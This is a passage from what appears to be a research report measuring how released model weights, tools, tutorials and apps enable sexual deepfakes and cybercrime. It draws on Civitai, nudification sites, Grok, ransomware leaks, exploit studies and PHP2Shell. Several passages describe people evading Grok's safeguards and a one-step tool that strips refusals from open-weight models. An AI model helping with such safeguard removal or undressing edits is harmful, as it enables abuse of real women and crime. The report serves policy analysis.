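For the first, they collected every variant that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models that has since banned variants of real people. People downloaded these 34,439 variants 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. An initial check suggested that almost all were meant to produce photorealistic images of identifiable people.

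For the second, they took 15,349 variants of two popular families of open-weight image models from Civitai and another large hosting site. They judged from the names and descriptions that 2,083 were for depicting real people. Of these, 2,008 depicted women. The 96% figure therefore describes these 2,083 variants, not the 34,439. It is probably about right for both sets, because 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" variants also depicted women.

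None of these numbers counts images or victims. The average "Celebrity" variant had about 430 downloads, and each download could lead to thousands of images or to none. Collectors may download hundreds of files they hardly use. Several variants often depict the same woman. Cui and colleagues found 864 sexual variants made to depict specific people, nearly all female celebrities, but these depicted only 492 different celebrities.

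Not every download served a sexual purpose, either. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants as "sexy" and only about 0.3% with openly explicit terms. Civitai's rules prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to leave such tags out, and the true share is unknown. The count also misses variants that people kept private or shared in closed groups. It is best read as a measure of supply, or how easily a stranger could find a way to fake images of a particular woman.

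A small group produced much of that supply. Hawkins and colleagues found 2,804 people who had uploaded a "Celebrity" variant. One had uploaded 975, and half had uploaded only one. Making a variant took as few as 20 photos and about 15 minutes, but it required a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, three times what a typical image model needs to run.

New weights seem to have increased the supply further. One of the two model families came out in August 2024, and uploads of "Celebrity" variants jumped the same month. By December, 44% of the new add-ons for that family on Civitai depicted real people. The timing is consistent with better weights leading to more abuse, but fine-tuning was also becoming cheaper, and the researchers had no comparison group.

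### From celebrities to acquaintances

A method that needs 20 good photos is suited to targeting celebrities. Newer models can work from one photo, which puts almost anybody at risk. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 sexual deepfakes from an anonymous forum over 41 days in early 2026, and classed 55.8% as showing non-celebrities. In earlier studies the share was 4.7%.

The change is real but probably smaller than these two figures suggest. At least one of the earlier studies covered a marketplace that allowed only deepfakes of celebrities, whereas anyone could ask for anything on this forum. The classifier was also right on only 88 of the 100 images checked, so the 55.8% majority is not certain. Still, requests for deepfakes of non-celebrities outnumbered those for celebrities almost three to one.

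The choice of model varied with the target. One open-weight model accounted for 36% of the fully synthetic images of celebrities but only 18% of those of other people. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the many ready-made variants of that model that depict particular celebrities. Someone who wants to fake images of a colleague won't find a variant made for her.

Variants of a specific person are even less necessary for video, because a video model can animate a single picture. About a third of the collection was video, mostly clips of five to eight seconds. The developer of the most widely used video model had reported filtering inappropriate material out of its training data, but other people could restore the model's ability to generate it by fine-tuning. This fits the evidence that filtering protects less well against simple abilities.

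### Paying someone who has the skill

People without the skill can also pay someone who has it. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) studied Bounties, a Civitai feature where users offered rewards for things they wanted made. They found 4,847 requests between October 2023 and January 2025. Customers wanted a fine-tuned add-on in 2,984 of them (62%) and a finished image in 1,475. They had paid out on 84% of all requests by the time the researchers collected the data.

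Rewards averaged $6.00 for adult requests and $5.30 for the rest, though some customers paid extra outside the system. A person who could not fine-tune a model could evidently get someone else to do it for a few dollars, and would then have a file that could produce any number of images.

The evidence about deepfakes is thinner. Ghosh and colleagues confirmed 323 requests for the likeness of a real person, about 7% of the total, and 289 of these were for women. Only 24 were openly sexual. Some of the other 299 may have been harmless, but a variant made for an innocent portrait can also produce a sexual one, so the wording of a request is weak evidence of later use. Civitai banned bounties for the likenesses of real people in August 2024, but some continued to appear.

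Other markets sell the same kind of labour. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* cites a 2023 count of over 1,700 paid services that make deepfakes to order. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* found 593 offers of AI-made sexual content on a large freelancing site, including offers to train a custom model. About 83% advertised features that would allow deepfakes, and three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. More than half of the sellers aimed their offers at a subscription platform for adult content, so their customers may, in many cases, want to earn money from invented people. The study shows that the skill is for sale, but not how often abusers buy it.

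Asking for a free image is less reliable. On the forum threads that Medeiros and colleagues studied, their software matched only 62 of 17,702 requests for an image with a reply that supplied one. The software misses some replies, but even if it found only a tenth of them, most requests would still have failed. In the same threads, 75% of requests for resources were for ways to make images oneself. Members also looked down on commercial apps, and 30% of the reactions to links to them were negative. These members took some pride in making images themselves, so they are a poor guide to what other people use.

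### Nudification apps

An app removes the need for skill, equipment and contacts. Ding and colleagues mention an "undressing" app from 2019 that already had over 95,000 users. It could not generate images of men, because its makers had trained it only on images of women.

Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 nudification websites in July 2024. They went through each site as a customer would, but for ethical reasons they uploaded no photos, so their results concern what the sites advertised. No site required technical ability. Nineteen specialised in images of women, and nine offered to place the person in a sexual scene. Half mentioned that the user needed the person's consent, and only some asked the user to confirm it.

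The most recent measurement is much larger. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the online harms research organisation ISD, identified 181 websites where a user could upload a photo of a real person and get back a sexualised image or video. ISD estimated that the sites had 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. The biggest had over 9 million. About half of the visits to the top ten sites were direct, which suggests many returning users, and another quarter came from search engines. Social media accounted for under 4%.

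In 2023, Graphika counted 24 million visitors in one month to 34 providers. The market has probably grown since then, but the two totals don't measure how much, because ISD searched more widely and included face-swap sites and general image editors without proper safeguards, whose visitors may not be there to make deepfake abuse. Anyone who visits two sites probably counts twice. The number of sites also overstates the number of businesses, since ISD found that a smaller group of connected operators runs many of them.

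Some sites sell their service to other sites. Five of the 20 that Gibson and colleagues examined offered their highest-paying customers access through an API. A customer could use this to start a new nudification site, according to an article published by USENIX, a computing association. The new site's operator would not need model weights or any knowledge of AI. According to the same article, one site claims in its advertising to have over 100,000 daily users.

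Prices are low enough that they hardly deter anyone. According to ISD, sites typically give away one to five images, then charge 10 to 50 cents per image or $10 to $20 for a monthly subscription. Cui and colleagues cite a price of six cents.

Estimates of income vary with what they include. Ding and colleagues report that the publication Indicator valued the trade at over $36 million. They also cite the Tech Transparency Project, which in 2026 found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress a woman in a photo or put her in a bikini. Those apps had taken in $117 million and been downloaded 705 million times. With so many downloads, many users almost certainly wanted an ordinary photo editor, so the revenue from abuse alone is unknown.

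The apps have also changed who spreads the practice. The face-swap forums relied on people who could teach others, whereas anyone can spread an app by sharing a link. Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 posts that mentioned a nudification app in six communities on a mainstream discussion site. Two-thirds of these posts contained a referral link, which typically earned the poster free credits when someone else signed up. Some sites also pay commissions of up to 50%.

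### Grok

Grok was even easier to use than an app. On X, a user could reply to a woman's photo and ask the chatbot in plain words to change her clothes. The altered picture then appeared in the same thread. The user did not need to download a model, follow a guide or find a specialised site. The reply also showed the image to the woman and her followers, which an app does not do by itself.

Some people had discovered this well before the scandal. Between June and November 2025, before the surge at the end of December, Grok accounted for 12.9% of the mentions of AI models in the threads that Medeiros and colleagues studied, slightly more than a leading open-weight image model.

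Estimates of its scale differ widely:

- Ding and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report of over 6,700 images an hour.
- Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That works out at about 11,400 an hour.
- ISD searched X for posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance and found over 428,000 between November 2025 and 1 April 2026, most of them between late December and 11 January.

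The last two figures do not necessarily conflict, because ISD counted only public requests that matched its search terms, and one request can produce several images. The totals also depend heavily on what a researcher counts as "sexualised", since many users asked for a bikini. The figure of 3 million should be treated as a rough estimate, but even by ISD's narrower count, people made hundreds of thousands of such requests in a few weeks. By comparison, the "Celebrity" variants on Civitai took over two years to reach 15 million downloads.

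The company introduced a paywall on 9 January, but users could still reach the model by other routes. On 14 January it added safeguards against "undressing" edits, and Grok then appears to have stopped producing what these users wanted. ISD still found over 33,000 requests in February and over 15,000 in March, so demand had fallen a long way but not disappeared. Images from December were still on the platform in late March.

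Know-how still had some value, even here. Ding and colleagues cite a report from early January about a group chat in which thousands of people worked on getting past Grok's remaining restrictions. Journalists at WIRED found that people had also used ChatGPT and Gemini to alter photos of women to show them in bikinis. A tutorial for a hosted model explains how to get around its safeguards, so it helps more when the safeguards are stronger. Grok had few safeguards against most of what people asked it for that winter.

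### Abuse imagery of children

Evidence on deepfake abuse of children suggests that different offenders use different layers. The 2023 study by Thiel and colleagues traced most of the computer-generated material on dedicated forums to one family of open image models. Pupils who target their classmates use apps. Medeiros and colleagues cite reports from nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, with at least 600 victims, counting only the cases that became public.

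They also say that the US clearing house for such material received over 30,000 reports in 2025 of people trying to generate it with AI. These reports miss what people do with weights on private computers, so they can't show which layer offenders use most.

Hosting sites have been stricter about deepfake abuse of minors than of adults. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for abusive images of minors and was removing five to ten such models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no variant on the site meant to depict minors realistically. A site that checks uploads can evidently keep such files out of public view, though they may circulate elsewhere.

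### What lies beneath an app

Ding and colleagues used more than a hundred sources to map the technologies behind deepfake abuse. They sort these technologies into eleven categories with five roles.

| Role | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Creating images | Training datasets; AI models; interfaces, such as apps and chatbots |
| Distributing images | Social media, messaging services and dedicated sites |
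| Helping people find the means | Forums for makers; search engines; advertising platforms; app stores |
| Infrastructure | Sites for sharing code and models; essential services such as cloud hosting |
| Making money | Payment processors |

Weights, tools and tutorials correspond roughly to models, interfaces and forums. The other eight categories fall outside these three layers, and apps depend on several of those categories. For example, an audit of 85 nudification sites found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62.

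In the map's first row, developers train a model on a dataset, and an interface passes the user's photo to the model. One model can have several interfaces, as Grok does. An operator could also replace the model behind an app without customers noticing.

ISD says that nudification tools are typically built on open image models, but it did not measure this. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* also asserts a connection between the two, but no known study has traced it. An app maker would have good reason to choose open weights, since they are free, they already produce realistic bodies, and nobody can cut off access to them.

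The best indirect evidence comes from the images themselves. Cui and colleagues ran their collection through a commercial detector that guesses which model produced a picture. It attributed 58% of the fully synthetic images to two families of open-weight models, and 74% of the videos to two open-weight video models. The detector can't tell whether someone ran the model at home or used an app that ran it for them, but that hardly matters here because it identifies the underlying model in both cases.

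The finding has two weaknesses. The model names are a program's best guesses, and the researchers left out pictures in which only the clothing had changed, because the detector often mistakes these for real photos. Nudification apps specialise in those pictures. The finding is therefore strong evidence that most of what this forum produces is made with open weights, but weaker evidence about the apps.

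Far more people seem to use apps than download weights. The "Celebrity" variants averaged under 600,000 downloads a month, compared with 40 million monthly visitors to nudification sites. The figures come from different years and count different things, but a gap of around seventy times is too large for those differences to explain fully. If researchers surveyed people about what they had used, they would find mostly apps and chatbots, and might conclude that released weights hardly mattered.

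That conclusion would be wrong if most apps run on those weights. But apps can exist without released weights. Undressing apps existed in 2019, three years before the first photorealistic open-weight generator, and Grok ran on a company's own closed model. Open weights probably made the apps better, cheaper and able to do more, such as producing sexual scenes and video. Nobody has measured how many of today's 40 million monthly visitors would have settled for the cruder fakes of 2019.

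## Malware kits, leaked code and published exploits

Researchers can often work out where malicious software, or malware, came from, whereas they can't easily tell which model a nudification app runs on. Programs built from the same code resemble each other, and security companies collect huge numbers of samples. Criminals also fall out and publish each other's secrets. Separate leaks have included a gang's training manual without its main program, a program's source code, and a finished kit for producing working copies. Cybercrime is therefore the richest record of what people do when they get one layer without the others.

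Most malware has no weights, and the closest equivalent is its source code. Anyone who has the code can run it, change it and pass it on, and nobody can take it back. Turning it into a working program takes some skill, because something usually breaks along the way. But a competent programmer can write new malware in weeks or months, whereas hardly anyone can afford to train a leading AI model. Skilled criminals therefore probably gain less from leaked code than they would from leaked weights, relative to what they could have made themselves.

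A malware kit is finished criminal software that the user only has to configure. One kind, a builder, produces a ready-to-use copy of a malicious program from a few settings. Another kind, an exploit kit, is a website that checks visitors' computers for known flaws and infects the vulnerable ones.

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. Researchers often publish a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real but may work only under their lab's conditions.

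### Three ransomware leaks

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to restore them. Large gangs often leave the break-ins to affiliates, who use the gang's program and share the ransom.

In August 2021, an affiliate of the Conti gang who was angry about his pay posted its training material on a criminal forum. The manuals taught new recruits how to carry out an attack, but the leak didn't include the program that encrypts files. Cisco's research group Talos translated the material and judged it thorough enough for amateurs to carry out destructive attacks. Talos based that judgment on the text, and nobody appears to have published a count of attacks by people who learned from it. Defenders also studied the material.

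The source code of Babuk, another ransomware program, appeared on a Russian-language forum in September 2021. By mid-October, Talos had found a newcomer using a Babuk variant to attack mostly American victims and demand $10,000. More experienced groups later used the code too. In *Hypervisor Ransomware* (2023), Delamotte of the security company SentinelOne identified ten ransomware families that used Babuk's code to attack a popular kind of server software, all of which emerged between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. Delamotte thought the leak let some groups attack systems they otherwise lacked the expertise to target.

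LockBit was the most active ransomware gang when its builder leaked in September 2022, reportedly through an unhappy developer. Within about a week, another gang was using the builder. That gang could already work with source code, having relied on leaked Babuk and Conti code, but it switched when a finished tool became available. In August 2023 the security company Kaspersky reported that leaked builders had produced 312 of the 396 LockBit samples in its data. The ransom notes in 77 samples didn't mention LockBit. Most samples kept settings close to the defaults, which Kaspersky took as a sign of haste or laziness.

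| Leak | First known reuse by outsiders | Skill needed to use it | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conti's manual, August 2021 | None firmly documented | Enough to carry out the steps, and a ransomware program from elsewhere | No count of attacks |
| Babuk's source code, September 2021 | About six weeks | Programming | Ten ransomware families by May 2023 |
| LockBit's builder, September 2022 | About a week | Choosing settings | 312 samples by August 2023 |

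The tool appears to have spread fastest, and the entry for Conti's manual is blank. That blank is very weak evidence that the manual did little harm, because a person who learned from a manual looks like anyone who learned the same methods elsewhere, whereas a program made from leaked code carries traces of its origin.

The other two measurements are hard to compare as well. A single ransomware family can produce hundreds of samples, and counting either families or samples doesn't measure the number of attacks. The leaks also differed in more than their layer. LockBit had a famous name that could frighten victims, and its builder came out a year later, when more people may have been looking for free ransomware. LockBit's existing affiliates may have made some of the samples Kaspersky counted. Criminals using either program still had to break into a victim's network.

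Two of the gangs suffered more than one leak, which allows a slightly fairer comparison. Babuk's builder leaked in June 2021, before its source code, and within days somebody was using it to demand about $200 per victim, a sum small enough to suggest an amateur. The builder spread faster than the code, which is plausible because a finished tool works on the day it leaks. Conti's source code leaked in early 2022, after the gang declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and within about six weeks a group of political hackers had used it against Russian organisations. There is clearer evidence of attackers using Conti's code than its manual. Three gangs are far too few to estimate how many more attacks a tool causes than a manual does.

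### The spread of Mirai

The release of Mirai has been better measured. This malware hijacked cameras, routers and similar devices and combined them into a botnet, a network of infected machines that one operator controls and can use to overload a website with traffic. Its creators had already carried out some of the largest attacks ever recorded when they published the source code at the end of September 2016, apparently so that having the code would no longer identify them.

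In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked the malware for seven months. They found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with each other, which suggests that many separate operators had taken up the code. Some improved it, and in late November a new variant that could attack another type of router briefly pushed the number of infected devices to a peak of 600,000. The same wave of attacks knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline.

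The release's effect on the number of infected devices is less clear. The network company Level 3 counted 213,000 before the release and 493,000 by mid-October, a rise of 131%. Antonakakis and colleagues, using a different method, estimated 200,000–300,000 for much of the autumn. Mirai was also spreading fast before the release, infecting nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours in August, so some of the later growth would surely have happened anyway.

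The supply of vulnerable devices was limited, so the new operators competed for many of the same machines. A release can therefore add many attackers without adding nearly as many infections. In the formula for expected harm, the number of people who try rises, but the amount each achieves falls. Having more operators still widened the range of targets and meant that arresting Mirai's creators could no longer end the attacks.

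### Proof of concept or criminal kit

The ransomware leaks are only three cases, but Allodi and Massacci (2014) compared thousands of software flaws in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* to learn which ones people should fix first. They tested whether a published proof of concept or an exploit in a criminal kit was a better warning of real attacks than the severity score many organisations relied on.

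The researchers borrowed their method from the 1950s studies that linked smoking to lung cancer. Doctors in those studies started with patients who had the disease, found similar people who didn't, and looked back at who had smoked. The researchers started with software flaws that criminals had attacked, according to records from the security company Symantec. They then drew random samples of flaws with similar technical characteristics, so that differences such as how easy the flaws were to reach would not distort the result.

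An earlier version, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013), covers 49,599 known flaws. Proof-of-concept code existed for 8,122 of them, and more than 90 criminal kits together contained exploits for 114.

| Known flaws | Share with recorded attacks |
|---|---|
| In a criminal kit | 75.7% |
| With a published proof of concept, but not in a kit | 4.1% |
| Neither | 2.1% |

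Attacks on flaws included in kits were about 18 times as common as attacks on flaws with only a proof of concept. Those with only a proof of concept had roughly twice the attack rate of flaws with neither, but about 96% of them still had no recorded attack.

These figures are raw, before the matching. In the matched comparison, the 2013 version estimated that fixing flaws by severity score alone would reduce risk by only 3%, and that also considering proofs of concept or kits could raise this to as much as 60%. The 2014 version concludes that choosing which flaws to fix by high severity score is no better than choosing at random, that a proof of concept is a significantly better guide, and that presence on the black market is the best guide. A related study, *Quantitative Assessment of Risk Reduction with Cybercrime Black Market Monitoring* (Allodi, Shim and Massacci, 2013), estimated that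 following the criminal market could prevent up to 20% more attacks than following severity scores.

Kit makers choose flaws that they expect to be profitable, and may choose some because other criminals are already attacking them, so some of the flaws in kits would have attracted attacks without any kit. The proportion therefore doesn't measure a kit's marginal uplift, and the study can't show that packaging an exploit in a kit makes attacks 18 times as likely. The proportion does measure how well a kit predicts attacks, which is what a defender needs to know.

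The kits also covered fewer than 90 of the 1,277 flaws on which Symantec had recorded attacks. Proof-of-concept code existed for 393. Most of the attacked flaws were therefore in neither collection, although a few flaws in popular kits may have accounted for a large share of victims. This can't be determined from Symantec's records, which showed whether anyone had attacked a flaw but not how often, and left out attacks by individual hackers on specific companies. The figures are also old, and such kits have become much less common since browsers improved.

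### What happens after somebody publishes an exploit

Later research found a stronger connection between published code and attacks. *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2020) covers about 76,000 flaws from 2009 to 2018. Attackers had used 4,183 of them, and about half of those had published exploit code. Roughly 9,700 flaws in all had published code, so attackers used about a fifth of the flaws with code and about 3% of those without it.

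That is a sevenfold difference, compared with a twofold difference in Allodi and Massacci's table. The later study drew on more sources of attack data and didn't separate the flaws that criminal kits exploit from the rest. But selection affects this comparison too, because researchers and criminals are both drawn to flaws in popular software. Jacobs and colleagues also didn't find that attacks tended to begin when the code came out, as they should if criminals were mostly waiting for it.

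Published exploit code is also fairly rare. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues found in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (2020) that only about 4% of flaws had public exploit code within a year. Criminals who attack other flaws must write or buy the code.

The evidence about timing is better for the disclosure of flaws than for the release of exploits. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) identified 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of ten months before the public knew of them. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000. The secret attacks were typically few and targeted, but after disclosure other attackers could learn where to look. Disclosure also usually came with a fix, so the growth in attacks doesn't measure the growth in damage.

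Ransbotham and Mitra studied immediate disclosure, in which researchers publish a flaw without first giving the software's maker time to fix it. Using security alerts from 960 organisations, they found that it made attacks start sooner and reach slightly more targets, but that the total volume of attacks was slightly lower. Defenders evidently used the information too. One would expect this sort of mixed result from Shevlane and Dafoe's argument about software flaws.

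The contents of a proof of concept matter as well as its existence. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) describes a system that reads technical write-ups and proof-of-concept code as people publish them, then predicts whether anyone will develop a working exploit. Its predictions that one would appear were right 86% of the time, compared with 49% for earlier measures. A bare demonstration often leaves most of the work undone, and the system can partly detect how much remains. In October 2026 the security practitioner Sanabria cited a report by the company Root Evidence which suggested that public proofs of concept are a poor sign of whether criminals have a working exploit.

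### What criminals can buy ready-made

An attacker with a working exploit still needs other things, such as servers to run it from and a way to turn stolen data into money. Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018), in *Plug and Prey?*, asked which parts of a cybercrime business a newcomer could buy. They divided common types of cybercrime into components and looked for each one in listings from eight dark-web markets between 2011 and 2017.

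Most components were for sale, but the choice was often narrow and sales were modest for a criminal industry. The researchers estimated total revenue of at least $15 million over the six years and described the growth of ready-made crime as patchier than others had assumed. Cash-out services, which help criminals turn stolen accounts or card details into money, had the most listings and the highest revenue.

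This is weak evidence that cashing out is hard, since a busy market could also mean that the service is easy to supply. But it suggests that criminals often lack something other than malware. Better malware doesn't help a newcomer who can't get the money out. The study covered markets best known for selling drugs, so it missed the closed forums where more professional criminals trade. Ransomware affiliates now get a much more complete package than these markets offered, because one gang gives them the program and often helps with negotiation and payment.

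### AI in forum discussions

If AI had made cybercrime easy for beginners, it should come up when criminals discuss each stage of their work. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) sorts discussion on a dark-web fraud forum into six stages, from acquiring skills to carrying out a fraud and extracting the money.

AI was concentrated in the early stages. The stages labelled Execution and Extraction contained only 8 AI-related events out of more than 1,000. In the stage that covers building up capability, AI had become so ordinary that posts about it attracted no more engagement than other posts. People were discussing AI in that stage before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI was first mentioned in Execution 18 months after that release, and in Extraction 27 months after it. The researchers conclude that their data only partly support the common claim that AI lowers the barriers to cybercrime.

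That reading is fair and agrees with van Wegberg and colleagues on where fraud is difficult. People seem to discuss AI alongside tutorials and software when they are preparing, while the parts of fraud that involve banks and money seem to have changed less. But forum posts are an imperfect measure of use, because people may talk more about preparation than about crimes in progress, which they have good reason to keep quiet. The study also covers only one forum and one kind of crime, so it provides little evidence about malware.

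*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) studies a broader set of posts, which the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre gathered from many underground and dark-web forums, on subjects ranging from stolen accounts to romance scams and cheating at video games. The researchers search for terms such as "LLM", "Copilot" and "vibe coding", which means getting AI to write software from plain-language requests. Such searches detect interest in AI more reliably than successful use of it, because they miss criminals who use a coding assistant without mentioning it and can pick up advertisements for "AI" products that barely work.

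### Models without refusals, and the apps built on them

Model files are easier to count than how people use them privately. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the threat intelligence company 10a Labs, traces the supply of open-weight language models that people have altered to no longer refuse requests. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, the company found 3,471 such variants on a large model-hosting site. Other users had repackaged them into 8,164 compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary computers, an average of 2.4 per variant.

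At least 1,055 accounts made variants. Most made just one, and only 24% also repackaged models. At least 1,011 accounts repackaged variants, but three of them produced 52% of all the copies. A user who wants an altered model can therefore rely on other people's work without knowing how to make or repackage one.

The study contains something close to a natural experiment. Until November 2025, people needed a working knowledge of how language models function to remove a model's refusals. Then somebody released a tool that did it in one step. Makers published about 89 new variants a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of makers rose from roughly 640 to 1,055.

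The tool probably caused a good part of this increase. It accounted for 132 variants in its first month, 55.5% of the total, so people using other methods must have made about 106, slightly more than the earlier monthly average. The tool evidently added to the supply instead of just replacing older methods. But it accounted for only 54% of new variants in early 2026, so people using other methods were making more too. There were also more and better open-weight models to alter.

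The increase in variants did not immediately lead to more apps. 10a Labs identified 1,643 apps on a public code-sharing site that used or recommended a model of this kind. New ones rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the one-step tool came out, and 10a Labs attributes it to a service that made ready-to-run models easy to install. The instructions for 43% of the apps mentioned this service, while 14% mentioned downloading a model directly from the main hosting site. One family of models, which the service offered by default, accounted for 30% of the apps.

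This supports the view that packaging helps ordinary users more than another set of weights does, but doesn't prove it, because coding agents improved a great deal in 2025 and would have increased the number of new apps of every kind. The study didn't compare apps built on altered models with apps built on ordinary ones, so we can't tell whether the number built on altered models grew unusually fast.

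10a Labs classed 411 of the apps (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve harmless or harmful ends. General chatbots were the largest category at 37%, and only nine apps were dedicated malware generators. An AI model did the sorting, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement, so the 25% is a rough estimate. An app's existence also doesn't show that anyone committed a crime with it. Users give "stars" to projects they like, and the apps had about 11,600 in total, or around seven each. But the count leaves out private projects, where serious criminals are more likely to keep their software.

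Altering a model to remove its refusals doesn't always eliminate them. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj that found altered models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Compliance also doesn't show that a model is capable, since it can answer every question about malware and still write programs that fail.

### PHP2Shell

A case from October 2026 illustrates the difference between knowing about a flaw and having a tool that exploits it. PHP is a programming language behind some 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers noticed several bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 another team, with some help from AI, developed working exploits and told the foundation that maintains PHP. The foundation released emergency fixes on 21 October, and the two flaws became known as PHP2Shell.

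The team and a second security company, Trail of Bits, both withheld their exploits. Trail of Bits' chief executive described its version as reliable on normally configured servers. The public could read about the flaws, study the fixes and download other people's proofs of concept. But experts told Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, that most of those proofs of concept worked only in ideal laboratory conditions, and one called many of them "garbage and nonfunctional". A standard protection that makes memory flaws harder to exploit was stopping most people.

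Attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). One group of attackers was running a Mirai botnet, ten years after Mirai's code was released (Kovacs, 2026, *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*).

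Patching explains little of this early failure, because on 22 October more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services were running affected versions and only about 1 million had a fixed one. Some operators had protected themselves in other ways, and Japanese banks went offline, but most of the attackers lacked a working exploit.

SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that one laboratory had recorded over 50,000 attempted attacks from more than 600 addresses by 26 October. A researcher had also recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers that he had deliberately made easy to attack. This proved that some attackers had code that could work, but not that it worked on ordinary websites. Two large security companies had to withdraw reports of real break-ins, so early claims of success deserve caution.

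Skilled attackers needed less help. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Dream discovered and attributed to a Chinese group. The attackers wrote their own exploit for one brand of firewall, combined it with a second flaw and picked 240 targets out of about 19,000. They broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October, within three days of the fixes. Two of the 24 appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, and the attackers focused on those two. Another company, GreyNoise, had seen six successful attacks by 29 October.

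Dream also found that the attackers had installed Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and used two Chinese AI models, DeepSeek and Kimi. The evidence doesn't show what the AI contributed. People able to plan such a campaign might have written the exploit without AI, but more slowly.

Withholding the working exploits therefore seems to have held back the many people who depend on others' tools, but not a group that could make its own. The flaws were unusually hard to exploit, so the same approach might have failed with easier ones. The delay gave defenders time to install fixes, though it was unlikely to last. Someone had already built a scanner to find vulnerable servers, and the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that several groups probably had lists of targets ready for when a reliable exploit appeared.

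A related flaw that reopened the same route of attack became public in November (Arghire 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). On 3 December, Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) still left open whether October had been a real emergency or an overreaction. If mass break-ins had followed, that question would very likely have been settled by then.

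## What happened when a layer was taken away

The companies that developed exploits for PHP2Shell never released them. More often, somebody closes a forum, withdraws an app or deletes files that people are already using. These removals are a separate test of how much a layer matters. When a layer first appears, other things usually improve at the same time, so a rise in abuse has several possible causes. If the layer is a bottleneck, abuse should also fall when it is removed, unless people have a good substitute.

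People keep the files they downloaded and remember what they learned, so removing a layer doesn't fully undo its release. Abuse may fall only slightly after a removal even if the layer added a lot when it came out, because people may no longer need that particular copy or be able to replace it easily. Activity on a closed site always drops to zero, so researchers have to check whether it continues elsewhere.

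### The closure of MrDeepFakes

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. It prohibits publishing intimate images of people online without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them when notified. The president had indicated he would sign it, and it became law on 19 May. On 5 May the operators of MrDeepFakes closed the site, blaming a service provider that had permanently cut them off. Nobody has confirmed whether the Act prompted the closure.

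Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined whether people then shared fewer sexual deepfakes on other sites. They collected 48 weeks of posts, from November 2024 to September 2025, from three places:

- Site A, a large forum for sexual material with a section for deepfakes of people who have some public profile
- Site B, an image-sharing site whose users label their posts with categories such as "AI-generated"
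- the request board that Cui and colleagues studied a few months later

The request board is a measure of demand. In a random sample of 1,000 posts that opened a thread there, 86.1% asked for a sexual fake, and users often described the target as a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate.

The researchers built an artificial comparison group, called a synthetic control, because a simple before-and-after comparison would confuse the effect of the closure with a site's general growth. For Site A, they took the weekly number of posts in its other pornographic sections and found the weighted mix that best matched the deepfake section before 28 April. For example, if 60% of one section's count plus 40% of another's had closely tracked the deepfake section's count for months, the same mix should predict what that count would have been afterward without the law or the closure. The gap between the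 prediction and the real count is the estimated effect.

To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, treating each in turn as the affected one. On Site A, the deepfake section differed more from its prediction than any of the other 26 sections in the test. The chance of ranking first out of 27 by luck is 1 in 27, which gives a P value of 0.037.

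| Measure | Average weekly gap after 28 April | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfake posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Site A, newly active contributors of deepfakes | +111 | 0.037 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Site B, newly active contributors of "AI-generated" posts | +11 | 0.018 |
| Site B, "Fakes" posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" posts | −65 | 0.167 |
| Request board, posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |

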